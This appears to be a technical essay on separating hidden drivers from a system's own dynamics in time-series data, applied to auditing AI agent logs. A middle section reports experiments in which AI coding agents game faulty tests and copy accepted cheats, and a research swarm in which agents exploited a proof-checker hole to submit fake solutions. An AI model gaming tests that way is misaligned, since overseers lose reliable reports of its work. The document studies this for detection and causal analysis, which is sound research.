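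A system is strongly detectable if, whatever the input, the hidden state decays to zero whenever the observations stay at zero forever. When each input has a distinct effect on the state, the input must then decay to zero too. Yong and colleagues give an equivalent test for a system with n state variables and m inputs. The matrix with rows [zI − A, −G] and [C, 0] must have rank n + m for every complex z with |z| ≥ 1. If a system fails this test, no filter can give unbiased estimates of the state and the inputs, even without noise.

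When a system fails the test, small errors in the estimated input can also grow. Suppose a change in the input lowers interruptions by 1 the next day but raises them by 2 the day after, perhaps because the assistant asks fewer questions and its mistakes come to light later. Each estimate of the input then includes twice the previous estimate, so an error of 0.01 grows to about 10 in ten days. An investigator studying a past incident can run the calculation backwards from the last day, which halves the error at each step, but this does not help when z is exactly 1. Adding a series that responds differently to the input can solve the problem in both cases.

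### Unknown noise and false alarms

To decide whether an estimated input is larger than noise alone would produce, the analyst needs to know the noise level. Engineers often estimate it with autocovariance least squares. They run any stable filter, measure how its innovations correlate with their own past values, and find the noise variances that would produce those correlations.

*The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs ...* (Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues, 2022) proves that this method does not give a unique answer when there are unknown inputs, even if the analyst knows A, C and G exactly, and even if the analyst already knows the variance of either the state noise or the measurement noise. Because the inputs can take any values, the analyst has to discard every combination of series that they affect, and this removes information about the noise. In one example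 with two series, the method produces 40 equations for six distinct variances and covariances, but only two of the equations are independent. In the bug example, with one series and one input, nothing would be left to analyse. Kong and colleagues leave open whether other methods could succeed.

Uncertainty about the noise variance makes the false-alarm rate uncertain too. Suppose an analyst tests each of 200 days at the 5% level and expects ten false alarms. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, the actual rate is 17%, or about 33 false alarms. If the true variance is half the assumed one, the rate is 0.6%, or about one false alarm, but the test will miss many real inputs. The best solution is to measure the noise while the inputs are known to be constant. Kaplan did this for disposition tests by asking an unchanged model every question twice.

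### Inferring inputs with learned dynamics

Engineers can often work out A, G and C from the physics of a machine. For a language model agent, an analyst would have to learn the dynamics from the same logs that the unknown inputs affect. Neuroscientists face this problem too, because they record a small fraction of an animal's neurons, and those neurons receive signals from many that aren't recorded.

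Their best-known solution is LFADS, short for latent factor analysis via dynamical systems, which Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016) introduced in *LFADS*. It trains several neural networks together:

- An encoder reads the whole recording and estimates the hidden state at the start.
- A generator computes each later state from the one before, and computes every neuron's firing rate from the state.
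- A controller compares the recording with what the generator is producing, and can add an input to the generator at each step.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the recording but penalises inputs that stray from a distribution centred on zero. The controller should therefore add an input only when the generator cannot reproduce the recording without it. Sussillo and colleagues liken these inputs to the innovations of a Kalman filter.

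One test of LFADS used a simulated network of 50 neurons with chaotic activity. Each one-second trial included a single pulse of input at a random time. In most trials, the largest input that LFADS inferred was close to the time of the real pulse. But when the network was more strongly chaotic, LFADS also inferred inputs at times when there were none, and used them to reproduce activity that the network had generated by itself.

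Another test used recordings with no pulses. LFADS still inferred some input, about as much as it did during stretches without pulses in the other recordings. The inferred input was stronger on average around real pulses. An inferred input is therefore evidence of a real one only if it is larger than the level inferred when nothing was added.

### Why the split is ambiguous

The data alone cannot settle how much of a series comes from outside input and how much from the system's own dynamics. For any series x_t and any rule f for how it evolves, the inputs d_t = x_(t+1) − f(x_t) reproduce the series exactly. These inputs make up the whole series if f always predicts zero, and they are all zero if f is flexible enough to fit every movement.

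A flexible model can therefore absorb an input with a regular pattern. If a provider lowered reasoning effort every afternoon, a model trained on the logs could learn the daily rhythm as part of the agent's own behaviour. A model that is too simple does the opposite and attributes the agent's own behaviour to an input, as in the bug example with A = 0.9.

Sussillo and colleagues call the problem of separating inputs from dynamics ill-posed. LFADS resolves it with two penalties, one on the inputs and another on the complexity of the generator. Changing their relative strength changes how much activity the model attributes to inputs and how much to the system's own dynamics, so an analyst should check whether an inferred input still appears after reasonable changes to both penalties.

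### Evidence from neuroscience

Including every measurable input in the model can reduce the ambiguity. Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024) warn in *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* that when a model omits these inputs, an input's pattern over time can look like the brain's own dynamics. Their linear method includes the measured inputs. According to USC Viterbi's *New Algorithm Disentangles Intrinsic Brain Patterns From Sensory Inputs* (2024), separating out the effect of what the subjects saw revealed dynamics that were surprisingly consistent across subjects.

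Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025) extended the approach to nonlinear systems in *BRAID*. They used motor cortex recordings from a monkey reaching for targets, with the target's location as the measured input. BRAID's forecasts of the monkey's movements 200 milliseconds ahead had a correlation of 0.80 with the real movements, compared with 0.67 for an earlier method that ignored the input. Part of the improvement may come from training BRAID to forecast several steps ahead, since the earlier method was not trained this way. Vahidi and colleagues point out that an inferred input, unlike a measured one, adds no new information, because the model calculates it from signals it already has.

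Spurious dynamics can also arise in parts of a model that barely affect its output. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) trained models with ten hidden dimensions on simulated neurons driven by a three-dimensional system. With a standard linear readout, about six of the ten dimensions had no effect on the predicted firing rates, yet the extra dimensions improved the fit. Their alternative, ODIN, discourages spurious dynamics by making nearly every change in the hidden state affect the predictions. It recovered the true hidden paths more accurately, but it assumes that there are no outside inputs. They say that inferring inputs is difficult because inputs and internal dynamics can explain the same changes.

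The clearest test comes from a simulated zebrafish whose entire circuit was known. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) removed the visual input from the true model of the fish's 36 neural units. The model's forecasts became worse than simply predicting that average activity would continue, so anyone choosing between models by forecast error would have rejected the correct one. The forecasts failed because activity in the model decayed to rest without the input, while the moving scenery kept activity going in the simulated fish.

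Next, they had a language model search for programs that forecast the activity, this time with the visual input included. The best program was far more accurate than standard forecasting methods on familiar kinds of scenery but did badly on a new kind. In that program, false connections among one group of neurons had largely replaced the real pathway from the senses. When the researchers gave the search the list of real connections but not their strengths, the error in the estimated connections fell more than 30-fold. Even in this easy case, where the simulation recorded all the relevant activity and inputs, an accurate forecast on familiar data did not show that the model had separated input from dynamics correctly.

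Incomplete records can cause the reverse error of attributing the system's own dynamics to an outside input. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* describes an input that reaches both recorded and unrecorded neurons. The unrecorded neurons later pass the signal to the recorded ones, and the analysis attributes this delayed activity directly to the input. An agent's logs have similar gaps because they often don't include the full reasoning that connects one action to the next.

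### What counts as a surprise in an agent's session

Nobody appears to have tried unknown-input filters or LFADS on the logs of an AI agent. Anyone who does will have to allow for the ways a long session can change an agent's behavior without any new outside input. The context, the text the model processes at each step, fills up with old output and error messages. A failed attempt can lead to another much like it. Accuracy can also fall as a conversation gets longer, as it did in Şenol's experiments.

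Such dynamics can look like an outside input. Suppose one bad search result causes a burst of errors, and 90% of the effect carries over from each turn to the next. An analyst who assumes that only 50% carries over will infer an input of 1 at the start, 0.4 on the next turn and 0.36 on the one after. Ten turns after the burst, the inferred input is still 0.15. This looks like a hidden change slowly wearing off, although nothing outside the session has changed since the first turn.

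The analyst therefore needs a baseline from sessions in which the model version, system prompt and settings are known. Running the same kinds of task in these sessions shows how errors, reading and reasoning normally change as a session gets longer, and how much input the method infers when nothing outside has changed. Only an inferred input larger than this should count as evidence of a hidden one. The baseline should come from the same model as the logs being investigated, because a monitor calibrated on one model can raise false alarms on another, as Dubey's did.

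If the known inputs never vary during the baseline, the model will absorb their effects into its dynamics. The analyst should therefore vary some of them, for example by running some sessions at high effort and others at low. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations that known interventions can distinguish models of decision-making that otherwise produce the same activity.

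An easier check is to compare the first turns of new sessions. The context then contains little besides the system prompt and the user's request, so the session has had no time to deteriorate. If first turns for similar requests change on a particular date, an outside input is a more likely explanation than a loop or a full context. This check does not work if the assistant loads notes from earlier sessions, because the notes can carry old mistakes into the new session.

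## Telling a common driver from series that influence each other

Using an unknown-input filter requires knowing how the system's own quantities affect one another. With log series, this is often uncertain. For example, shorter reasoning may have caused a model to read less, or a hidden setting may have changed both. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed what became the standard test for influence between time series, but a hidden driver can easily make its result wrong.

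### Granger causality

A series x "Granger-causes" y if past values of x improve forecasts of y that already use y's own past. To test this, the analyst regresses y on its own past, adds the past of x, and checks whether the forecast errors shrink by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a hidden driver z takes a new, independent value every day. It affects x one day later and y two days later:

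x_t = z_(t−1) + u_t

y_t = z_(t−2) + v_t

The noise terms u and v are independent, and z, u and v each have a variance of 1. Neither series affects the other, but yesterday's x and today's y both contain z_(t−2). Their covariance is 1 and each series has a variance of 2, so the coefficient of x in the regression is 0.5 and the R² is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Past values of y don't help forecast x, so an analyst using the test would conclude that x influences y but not the reverse. With 200 days of data, the coefficient is about eight standard errors from zero, and more data would make the analyst more confident in the mistake. If the analyst could add z_(t−2) to the regression, its coefficient would be 1 and the coefficient of x would fall to 0.

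Zheng and Kleinberg (2019) give a medical example in *Using Domain Knowledge to Overcome Latent Variables in Causal Inference*. Exercise tends to make people with type 1 diabetes eat, and it can also lower their blood sugar. A study that records meals and blood sugar but not exercise may find that eating lowers blood sugar.

The false effect can be larger than a real one. In *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components*, Geiger, Zhang and colleagues (2014) construct a system in which one series affects another with a coefficient of 0.1, the second has no effect on the first, and a persistent hidden driver affects both. Granger's regression gives 0.08 for the real effect and 0.35 for the nonexistent one. They point out that Granger's original definition avoids this problem because its forecast uses all relevant information, which no real dataset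 contains.

### Adding hidden series to the model

A vector autoregression forecasts every series in a panel from the previous values of all of them. Geiger and colleagues include hidden series Z alongside the observed series X:

X_t = B X_(t−1) + C Z_(t−1) + noise

Z_t = D X_(t−1) + E Z_(t−1) + noise

The matrix B contains the influences among the observed series, and C contains the effects of the hidden ones. The model assumes linear, stable dynamics in which only the previous day matters, and no more hidden series than observed ones. Apart from exceptional parameter values, Geiger and colleagues prove that:

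- If all the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine B uniquely. They also determine the relative effects of each hidden series that influences at least two observed ones.
- If the observed series do not affect the hidden ones (D = 0), the data narrow B down to a finite list, even with Gaussian noise. For K observed series the list can have (2K choose K) entries, which is 20 for three series and 184,756 for ten.

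Non-Gaussian noise helps because the shape of its distribution carries information about how the shocks were mixed, whereas a mixture of Gaussian shocks can look the same after a rotation, as with the factors earlier. The second condition is plausible for a provider's setting over a few days, before user complaints can affect it. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) makes the same assumption but also uses data from interventions.

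These results are hard to use on short logs. Even with one observed and one hidden series, the method for the second condition needed at least 1,000 time points for reasonable estimates. Geiger and colleagues also tried the method for non-Gaussian noise on 340 months of cheese, butter and milk prices, with the milk price hidden. The estimated influences between cheese and butter were close to those estimated from all three series, but an ordinary regression that ignored milk came slightly closer. The estimated effects of the hidden series did not match those of milk. The model's assumptions also failed a check, perhaps because prices depend on more than the previous month.

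### Searching for independences

Constraint-based search tests which series are independent once the analyst accounts for others, then keeps only the causal diagrams that fit the results. It does not need a linear model.

Suppose reasoning length and reads per edit rise and fall on the same days, and each also depends on its own value the day before. If reasoning affects reading, yesterday's reasoning helps forecast today's reading even after accounting for yesterday's reading, because yesterday's reasoning carries over into today's, which affects today's reading. If instead a new hidden shock moves both series each day, yesterday's reasoning adds nothing to that forecast. If yesterday's reading also adds nothing to a forecast of today's reasoning, neither series affects the other, and a hidden common cause explains their correlation.

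Entner and Hoyer's tsFCI (2010) applies this kind of search to time series. Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, introduced a more sensitive version, LPCMCI. When it tests whether two series are related, it also accounts for their already identified causes, including their own past, so less noise obscures the link. Both methods assume that:

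- the causal relationships stay the same throughout the sample
- there are no causal loops within a single time step
- influences do not cancel out so exactly that they leave no correlation

The result is a diagram in which an ordinary arrow means that one series affects another, directly or through unrecorded steps. A double-headed arrow means that neither affects the other and they share a hidden cause. A circle at the end of a link means that the data do not determine whether that end has an arrowhead. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) points out that LPCMCI often cannot narrow the possibilities to one diagram, even with unlimited data.

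A setting that stays the same for weeks is particularly difficult, because yesterday's reasoning and today's reading both reflect it and so remain correlated whatever else the analyst accounts for. The test in the example then cannot rule out a direct influence, and the diagram is likely to contain circles.

Gerhardus and Runge tried LPCMCI on three years of daily flows in the Danube basin. It correctly found that the Iller feeds the Danube at a station downstream, and that the Iller and the Isar share a hidden cause, presumably the weather. But with some settings it also found that the Isar affects the Danube at that station, which is impossible because the Isar joins further downstream. Reiser (2022) evaluated LPCMCI separately in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* and found it much better than random guessing but far from optimal, with the worst results on delayed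 influences.

Outside knowledge can help. Zheng and Kleinberg use known relationships, perhaps from another dataset, to estimate when a hidden event occurred, then include the reconstructed series in the search. They also check whether these relationships are consistent with the new data. An analyst who had measured the effects of low reasoning effort in controlled sessions could try the same approach on ordinary logs.

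All these methods need regular time steps, but raw logs contain individual events. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (Jin and Huang, 2026) studies event sequences in which one event can make others more likely for a while, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying hidden event streams. This approach could suit tool calls and interruptions, whose order is lost in daily totals.

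### Counting dimensions

Takens' theorem implies that, in a deterministic system, enough past values of one series usually determine the state of everything that drives it. The dimension of an effect, roughly the number of quantities needed to specify its state, is therefore at least as large as the dimension of its cause.

Benkő, Zlatniczki and colleagues (2018), in *Complete Inference of Causal Relations between Dynamical Systems*, estimate the dimension of each series from its past values, and the dimension of the two together. The method returns a probability for each of these relationships:

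| Relationship | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Independent | Joint = sum of the two |
| x drives y | Joint = that of y, which is larger than that of x |
| Each drives the other | Joint = that of x = that of y |
| Common driver only | Joint is larger than either, but smaller than their sum |

For example, suppose x and y each have two quantities of their own, and a hidden driver with two quantities affects both. Each series then has a dimension of 4, and their joint dimension is 6 because the driver counts only once.

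Benkő and colleagues tested this on brain recordings from 87 patients who were shown a flashing light, a known common driver of both halves of the brain. The estimated probability of a common driver rose during the flashes for two of the three pairs of electrodes. The third pair was at the front of the brain, farther from the areas that first receive visual signals.

Noise is the main obstacle to using the method on AI logs. In simulations, the method was almost always right when noise was below 1%, but no better than chance at 10%. In the earlier panel with loadings of 0.2, noise made up 96% of each series' variance.

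In *Unified causality analysis based on the degrees of freedom*, Telcs, Kurbucz and Jakovác (2025) extend the idea to systems with random shocks. They count how many past values an analyst must fix before earlier ones stop affecting the forecast. However, fixing each additional value leaves fewer days to analyse, and strong noise can still hide a driver.

Telcs and colleagues also argue that if x affects y directly and a hidden driver affects both, no method can detect the driver from those two series without further knowledge. Geiger and colleagues' assumptions about noise are one form of such knowledge. Without it, an analyst who correctly finds that short reasoning reduces reading cannot rule out a hidden setting that also affects both.

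An indirect measurement can cause the opposite mistake. In benvanik's later logs, the size of a signature field stands in for reasoning length. If something else also affects that field, a dimension test could indicate that signature size and reading share a hidden driver, when that driver is just the reasoning the field was meant to measure.

### Reconstructing the driver from two series

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical causality under invisible confounders*, try to recover the hidden driver as well as detect it. In their method, CIC, they train neural networks to split the recent values of x and of y into a shared part and a private part. If y contains all the information in x's past, x has no private part, and they infer that x affects y. If x has both a shared and a private part, they infer that x and y have a common driver and use the shared part as an estimate of it.

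The score is the size of the shared part divided by the total size of x's shared and private parts. In simulations, it was above 0.75 when x affected y, between 0.25 and 0.75 when the two had a common driver, and below 0.25 when they were unrelated. The reconstructed driver had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real one. The method worked well only with more than 2,000 time points, and the simulated noise was very low.

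The method did less well on real data. When Yan and colleagues removed known common causes from a network of rat genes, the reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the missing genes. In a plankton experiment, the effect of unmeasured nutrients appeared in the results as one species influencing another.

The intermediate scores are ambiguous in noisy data. Even when x influences y, some of the variation in x never reaches y, so CIC could report a common driver that does not exist.

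### Mutual influence can look like a factor

Factor models have the same problem on a larger scale, because series that influence one another can produce a dominant factor with no outside driver. Suppose each of 50 series equals 0.018 times the sum of all 50 on the previous day, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Each influence would be hard to detect, because with 200 days of data the standard error of a single coefficient would be about 0.07, four times the coefficient.

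Together, the influences are strong. A rise in the whole panel carries over to the next day with a factor of 50 × 0.018 = 0.9. Telcs and colleagues give the formula for the covariance matrix C of such a system:

C = QCQᵀ + SSᵀ

Here Q contains the influences and S describes the shocks. In this example, the largest eigenvalue of C is 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, well above the noise edge of 2.25 for a panel of this size, and all the others are 1. Every pair of series has a covariance of 0.085, exactly as if a hidden driver had a loading of 0.29 on every series. Comparing two halves of the panel would not help, because the halves influence each other.

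An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by regressing each series on the previous day's panel average and examining the residuals. If the series influence one another from one day to the next, the residuals are independent noise, and their largest eigenvalue should be about 2.25. A hidden driver with the same strength and persistence adds a new shared shock to every series each day, which raises this eigenvalue to about 2.9. But if the series influence one another within a day, the residuals will be correlated in both cases.

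### Contagion among AI agents

The outputs of AI agents that read one another's work are series that influence each other, and the agents often also share a model, a prompt and a task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among such agents in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code to get around the tests, and they counted as cheating if they did, for example by returning the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

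The best evidence of contagion comes from experiments in which Vaid edited the record of teammates' work and kept everything else the same:

| Change to the record | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one accepted cheat | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| Add one accepted cheat | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| Add one accepted cheat | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| Add a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |

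Agents in both groups had the same model, instructions and problems, so a hidden driver could not explain these differences. The effect depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Seeing an accepted cheat on one problem can also make agents more likely to cheat on the next. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

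Other results show how a shared input can look like contagion. Among agents who saw no teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. (The first group worked alone and the second in teams, so that statement was not quite the only difference.) Someone reading the logs without the prompt would see many agents start cheating at about the same time, and might look for one agent that the others had copied.

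The source of a cheat may not matter much either. Showing lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous code snippet raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate made no difference. A snippet in a shared system prompt could therefore have a similar effect on every agent at once.

Vaid also reports that 34% of agents cheated after seeing cheats that an AI reviewer had almost all rejected. That experiment had no matching control group that saw no cheats. In the experiment in the table, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated with no cheats in the record, so the 34% alone does not show that rejected cheats spread.

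### The networks of 256 agents

Vaid reports results from 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A shared prompt could produce a gap like this without contagion. Suppose half the networks get a prompt that gives each agent a 50% chance of cheating, and the other half get one that prevents cheating. In the first half, 98% of agents have at least one cheating neighbour among their six (1 − 0.5⁶). Across all the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheat 50% of the time, and the others less than 1% of the time.

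Vaid's networks had different problems but not different hidden prompts. Cheating reached 30% on one problem in the networks without warnings, while none of the 3,055 agents on the other problem cheated. Pooling the two problems would therefore exaggerate the effect of neighbours. Pooling rounds would also exaggerate it if cheating rose over time for a reason other than neighbours' influence, because agents in later rounds would have more cheating neighbours and also be more likely to cheat.

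The first round shows that something besides the planted cheater was involved. In the networks without warnings, 11% of the agents working on the first problem cheated in that round. Only six of the other 191 agents in each network, or 3%, could have been neighbours of the planted cheater, so most of the early cheats came from agents who had not seen another agent cheat.

Vaid noticed this and ran another experiment. In teams of seven, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. That could explain most of the first round's cheating. Cheating then rose to 30% over the next three rounds, and the record-editing experiments make contagion a likely reason. But we can't tell how much of the rise contagion caused without a comparison to networks with no planted cheater. Comparing the planted cheater's neighbours with other agents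 on the same problem in the first round would be more informative than the overall 44% and 2%.

### What passive logs could show

In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (September 2026), Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described cheating that nobody had planted. They had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and the cheating began when the agents reached harder ones. According to tbreak, one agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread to the remaining problems through a shared library within 27 minutes. The agents had a common reason to cheat, since they all used the same model and faced the same hard problems, but they could also copy one another through the library.

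An analyst with the logs of such a swarm has an advantage over an economist or a neuroscientist, because the logs may record exactly what each agent read and when. If an agent cheated before it opened any teammate's work or received any messages, it did not copy the cheat from a teammate. If many agents did this, that would suggest a common cause, such as the prompt, the task or the model. Similar code is a less reliable clue, because every cheating agent in Vaid's first experiment wrote original code.

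Showing that an agent did copy is harder. Cheating after exposure could be contagion, but a new prompt that reached servers one after another would create the same delays, just as z reached x before y. The analyst can compare agents that had opened the shared record with agents that had not, matching them on model, prompt version, problem and round. Even then, agents that were stuck may have been more likely both to open the record and to cheat.

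An accidental outage could provide better evidence. If it hid the shared record from some agents for an hour, and was unrelated to their tasks or prompts, a lower rate of cheating among them would be good evidence of contagion. It would not show why the first agent cheated, or whether a hidden instruction had made the others more willing to copy it.

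## When responses are not proportional to the driver

The factor model, the Kalman filter and the unknown-input filter all assume that each log series responds in proportion to the driver. Language models often don't behave this way, and the methods can then miss a driver or count it twice. An alternative method from physics looks for times when a system returned to an earlier state. It allows for almost any shape of response, but AI logs only partly meet its other conditions.

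### Ceilings, thresholds and combined instructions

Many log series are rates, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a hidden change adds 1 to the log-odds that a user interrupts a session, a rate of 50% rises to 73%, but a rate of 5% rises only to 12.5% and a rate of 95% to 98.1%. Users with different habits would therefore appear to respond differently to the same change. Working with log-odds instead of rates removes this problem. (Adding half an event to each count avoids infinite values on days with no interruptions.)

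Thresholds are harder to remove. Suppose Claude Code's model makes up facts only when it emits no reasoning, as in the complaint that bcherny investigated. Cutting the reasoning from 2,000 characters to 1,000 would not change the number of invented facts, but cutting it from 100 to none would raise the number a lot. The count of invented facts would have a loading of zero until the reasoning first dropped to none, and the sudden increase would then look like the effect of a new driver.

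Neither problem matters much if the driver has only two values, because a straight line fits any two points. Three values are enough to cause trouble. Suppose effort is low, medium or high equally often, coded as −1, 0 and 1. Half the log series respond in proportion to effort. The other half, such as interruptions by a user who dislikes both haste and delay, respond equally to low and high effort. The two groups have zero covariance, so principal components would find two uncorrelated factors even though there is only one driver. Plotting one factor against the other would reveal the mistake, because the points would form a V.

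Prompt instructions can also change one another's effects. The table gives invented values of reads per edit for two lines in a system prompt:

| | Without line B | With line B |
|---|---|---|
| Without line A | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| With line A | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Line A lowers reading by 1 on its own but by 3.5 when line B is present. If the share of sessions with line B rises from 20% to 80%, the average effect of line A goes from −1.5 to −3. An analyst would see the loading on line A double even though nobody had edited it. A linear model can treat each combination of lines as a separate driver, but ten lines would require 1,023 drivers.

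### A driver that covariance misses

A driver can affect every series in a panel and leave all the covariances at zero. Let z be a hidden driver that equals 1 on calm days and 3 on disturbed days, with equal chance, and let two log series be

y₁ = z·a and y₂ = z·b

where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is the average of z² times the averages of a and b, or 5 × 0 × 0 = 0. But y₁² and y₂² both equal z², so the squares are perfectly correlated. The driver changes how far the series move from their averages and has no effect on the direction.

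Principal components would be misleading in a panel of 50 such series over 200 days. Disturbed days supply 90% of the variance, so the panel behaves as if it had fewer days, and the largest eigenvalue is about 2.7, above the noise edge of 2.25. An auditor would therefore report a factor, but its loadings would be random. Estimating the factor separately from two halves of the panel would reveal the error, because the two estimated paths would be uncorrelated.

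Real series would not have such tidy signs. If a and b are normally distributed instead, the squares have a correlation of only 0.16, while the absolute values have a correlation of 0.26. With 50 series, a correlation of 0.26 gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 49 × 0.26 = 13.7, so principal components applied to the absolute values would find the driver easily.

### Choosing what to measure

For example, a hidden increase in an AI service's temperature makes its answers more varied but may leave their average length or quality the same. An analyst who keeps only daily means would then miss the change, so the panel should also include measures of spread.

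It should include rates of rare events too. If the share of turns without reasoning rises from 2% to 10% while the average reasoning length in the other turns rises from 612 to 667 characters, mean reasoning length across all turns stays at about 600. With 1,000 turns a day, the share of turns without reasoning has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so one day of data would clearly show the rise.

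The analyst should calculate spread from individual turns, not from daily averages. An average of 400 turns varies half as much as an average of 100, so the spread of daily averages falls whenever usage grows. In a panel of such measures, usage volume would look like a hidden driver.

### Filters for curved responses

If the analyst knows the shape of the response, versions of the Kalman filter can allow for it. The extended Kalman filter replaces the response curve with its tangent at the current forecast, which works when the curve is nearly straight over the range of likely errors. A particle filter instead tracks perhaps a thousand candidate values of the driver. Each day it moves them according to the law of motion, weights them by how probable they make the new data, and draws a new thousand in proportion to the weights. It can handle a threshold, but it also needs equations for the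 response. The method in *Reconstructing dynamics of complex systems from noisy time series with hidden variables* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2023) needs only the form of the equations. From one variable of the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, it recovered the other two variables and three unknown constants in about 100,000 time steps. Nobody has such equations for a coding assistant, although an analyst could measure how it responds to one known setting in controlled sessions.

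### When a response repeats, so does its driver

Recurrence methods do not need equations. Like the dimension-counting method, they use Takens' theorem to learn about a driver from a response's past values. A delay vector is a list of a series' most recent values.

Benkő and Somogyvári (2022), in *Reconstructing shared dynamics with a deep neural network*, give a case simple enough to solve by hand. A hidden driver z affects a series y according to

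y_t = r y_(t−1) (1 − y_(t−1) − β z_(t−1))

Suppose r = 3.99, β = 0.2, and y goes from 0.4 to 0.798. Rearranging the equation gives z = (1 − 0.4 − 0.798/(3.99 × 0.4))/0.2 = 0.5, so two successive values of y are enough to find the driver. In general, if the driver has d dimensions and the response has k of its own, a theorem by Jaroslav Stark guarantees that 2(d + k) + 1 values are enough, apart from exceptional cases.

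An analyst who doesn't know the equation can't do this calculation but can still use the fact that the delay vector determines the driver. If a response has the same delay vector at two times, the driver must have been in the same state at both. But when the driver returns to an earlier state, the delay vector may be different, because a response also depends on its own history. Timothy Sauer proved a theorem in 2004 that uses this asymmetry to reconstruct a driver from several responses.

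His algorithm links two times whenever any of the series is in nearly the same state at both. It then follows chains of links, so if day 1 matches day 2 in one series and day 2 matches day 3 in another, all three days belong to the same driver state. The zero-covariance example shows how this works. There, a single day's value already determines z, so no delays are necessary:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
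|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| y₂ | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Days 1 and 2 match in y₂, and days 2 and 3 match in y₁, so days 1 to 3 form one group. Days 4 and 5 match in y₁, and days 5 and 6 match in y₂, so days 4 to 6 form another. The groups are exactly the disturbed and calm days, which covariance could not separate. The algorithm does not show which group contains the disturbed days.

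In a harder test, a driver cycled through three values and affected four nearly identical chaotic series. The algorithm correctly sorted 1,000 time points into three groups. Sauer (2006) reproduces this test from the original paper in *Attractor Reconstruction I* and notes that the method needs more data when the responses are more alike, presumably because similar series tend to repeat at the same times and so add few new links. *Detection of periodic driving in nonautonomous difference equations* (Sauer, 2009) describes an algorithm for finding a driver's periodic behaviour from the responses alone.

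This approach is fragile because one false match merges two groups. In a panel of 50 series and 200 days, each day has 199 × 50 = 9,950 comparisons with other days. If noise causes a false match in 1 comparison in 10,000, each day has about one false link on average, and at that rate unrelated days begin to join into large groups.

### SHREC

Gilpin's method, SHREC, replaces Sauer's yes-or-no matches with links of varying strength, so that one false match does less damage:

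1. Build a delay vector for every series at every time point.
2. For each series, measure the distance between every pair of delay vectors. Convert the distances into link strengths, which are high for similar states and low for different ones. Each series now has its own network, in which the nodes are time points.
3. Combine these networks into one consensus network.
4. If the driver has a few distinct settings, use community detection, which divides a network into groups with strong links inside them. Each group is an estimated setting.
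5. If the driver varies continuously, give each time point a number v_i so that strongly linked times get similar numbers. This means minimising Σ A_ij (v_i − v_j)², where A_ij is the strength of the link between times i and j, while keeping the mean of v at 0 and its variance at 1. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.

Gilpin explains the last two steps with a random walker that moves between time points and is more likely to follow strong links. The walker spends a long time within a group of points with similar driver states before moving to another group, and SHREC uses these slow transitions to find the boundaries between these groups.

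The third step combines the link strengths from different series, which involves a compromise. Suppose four series have link strengths of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 between the same two days. The average is 0.3, which is robust to noise but may hide a real recurrence that is detectable in only one series. The maximum is 0.9, and using it with a cut-off reproduces Sauer's algorithm, including its sensitivity to false matches. An early version of SHREC has a parameter that can be set to give any value between the average and the maximum.

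Because the recovered path may be stretched as well as reversed, Gilpin scores it by its rank correlation with the real driver.

### Tests with known drivers

Gilpin ran the method on four datasets whose drivers he knew but did not give to the algorithm:

| Dataset | Observed series | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | Positions of drifting particles | A regular, slow forcing of the fluid |
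| Fetal electrocardiogram | Signals from several electrodes | The mother's breathing |
| Simulated yeast genes | Activity of regulated genes | Activity of the gene that regulates them |
| Plankton in a Swiss lake, over 20 years | Abundance of each species | Monthly temperature |

Overall, SHREC recovered the drivers more accurately than principal components, a Kalman filter, slow feature analysis (described below) and LFADS, the neural-network method from neuroscience. A convolutional neural network came second. In the turbulent flow, principal components failed to recover a perfectly regular wave because of the noise. SHREC also did well on the plankton data, although 30% of the values were missing. Gilpin tuned the competing methods on separate data but did not tune SHREC's settings, so the comparison does not favour SHREC in that respect.

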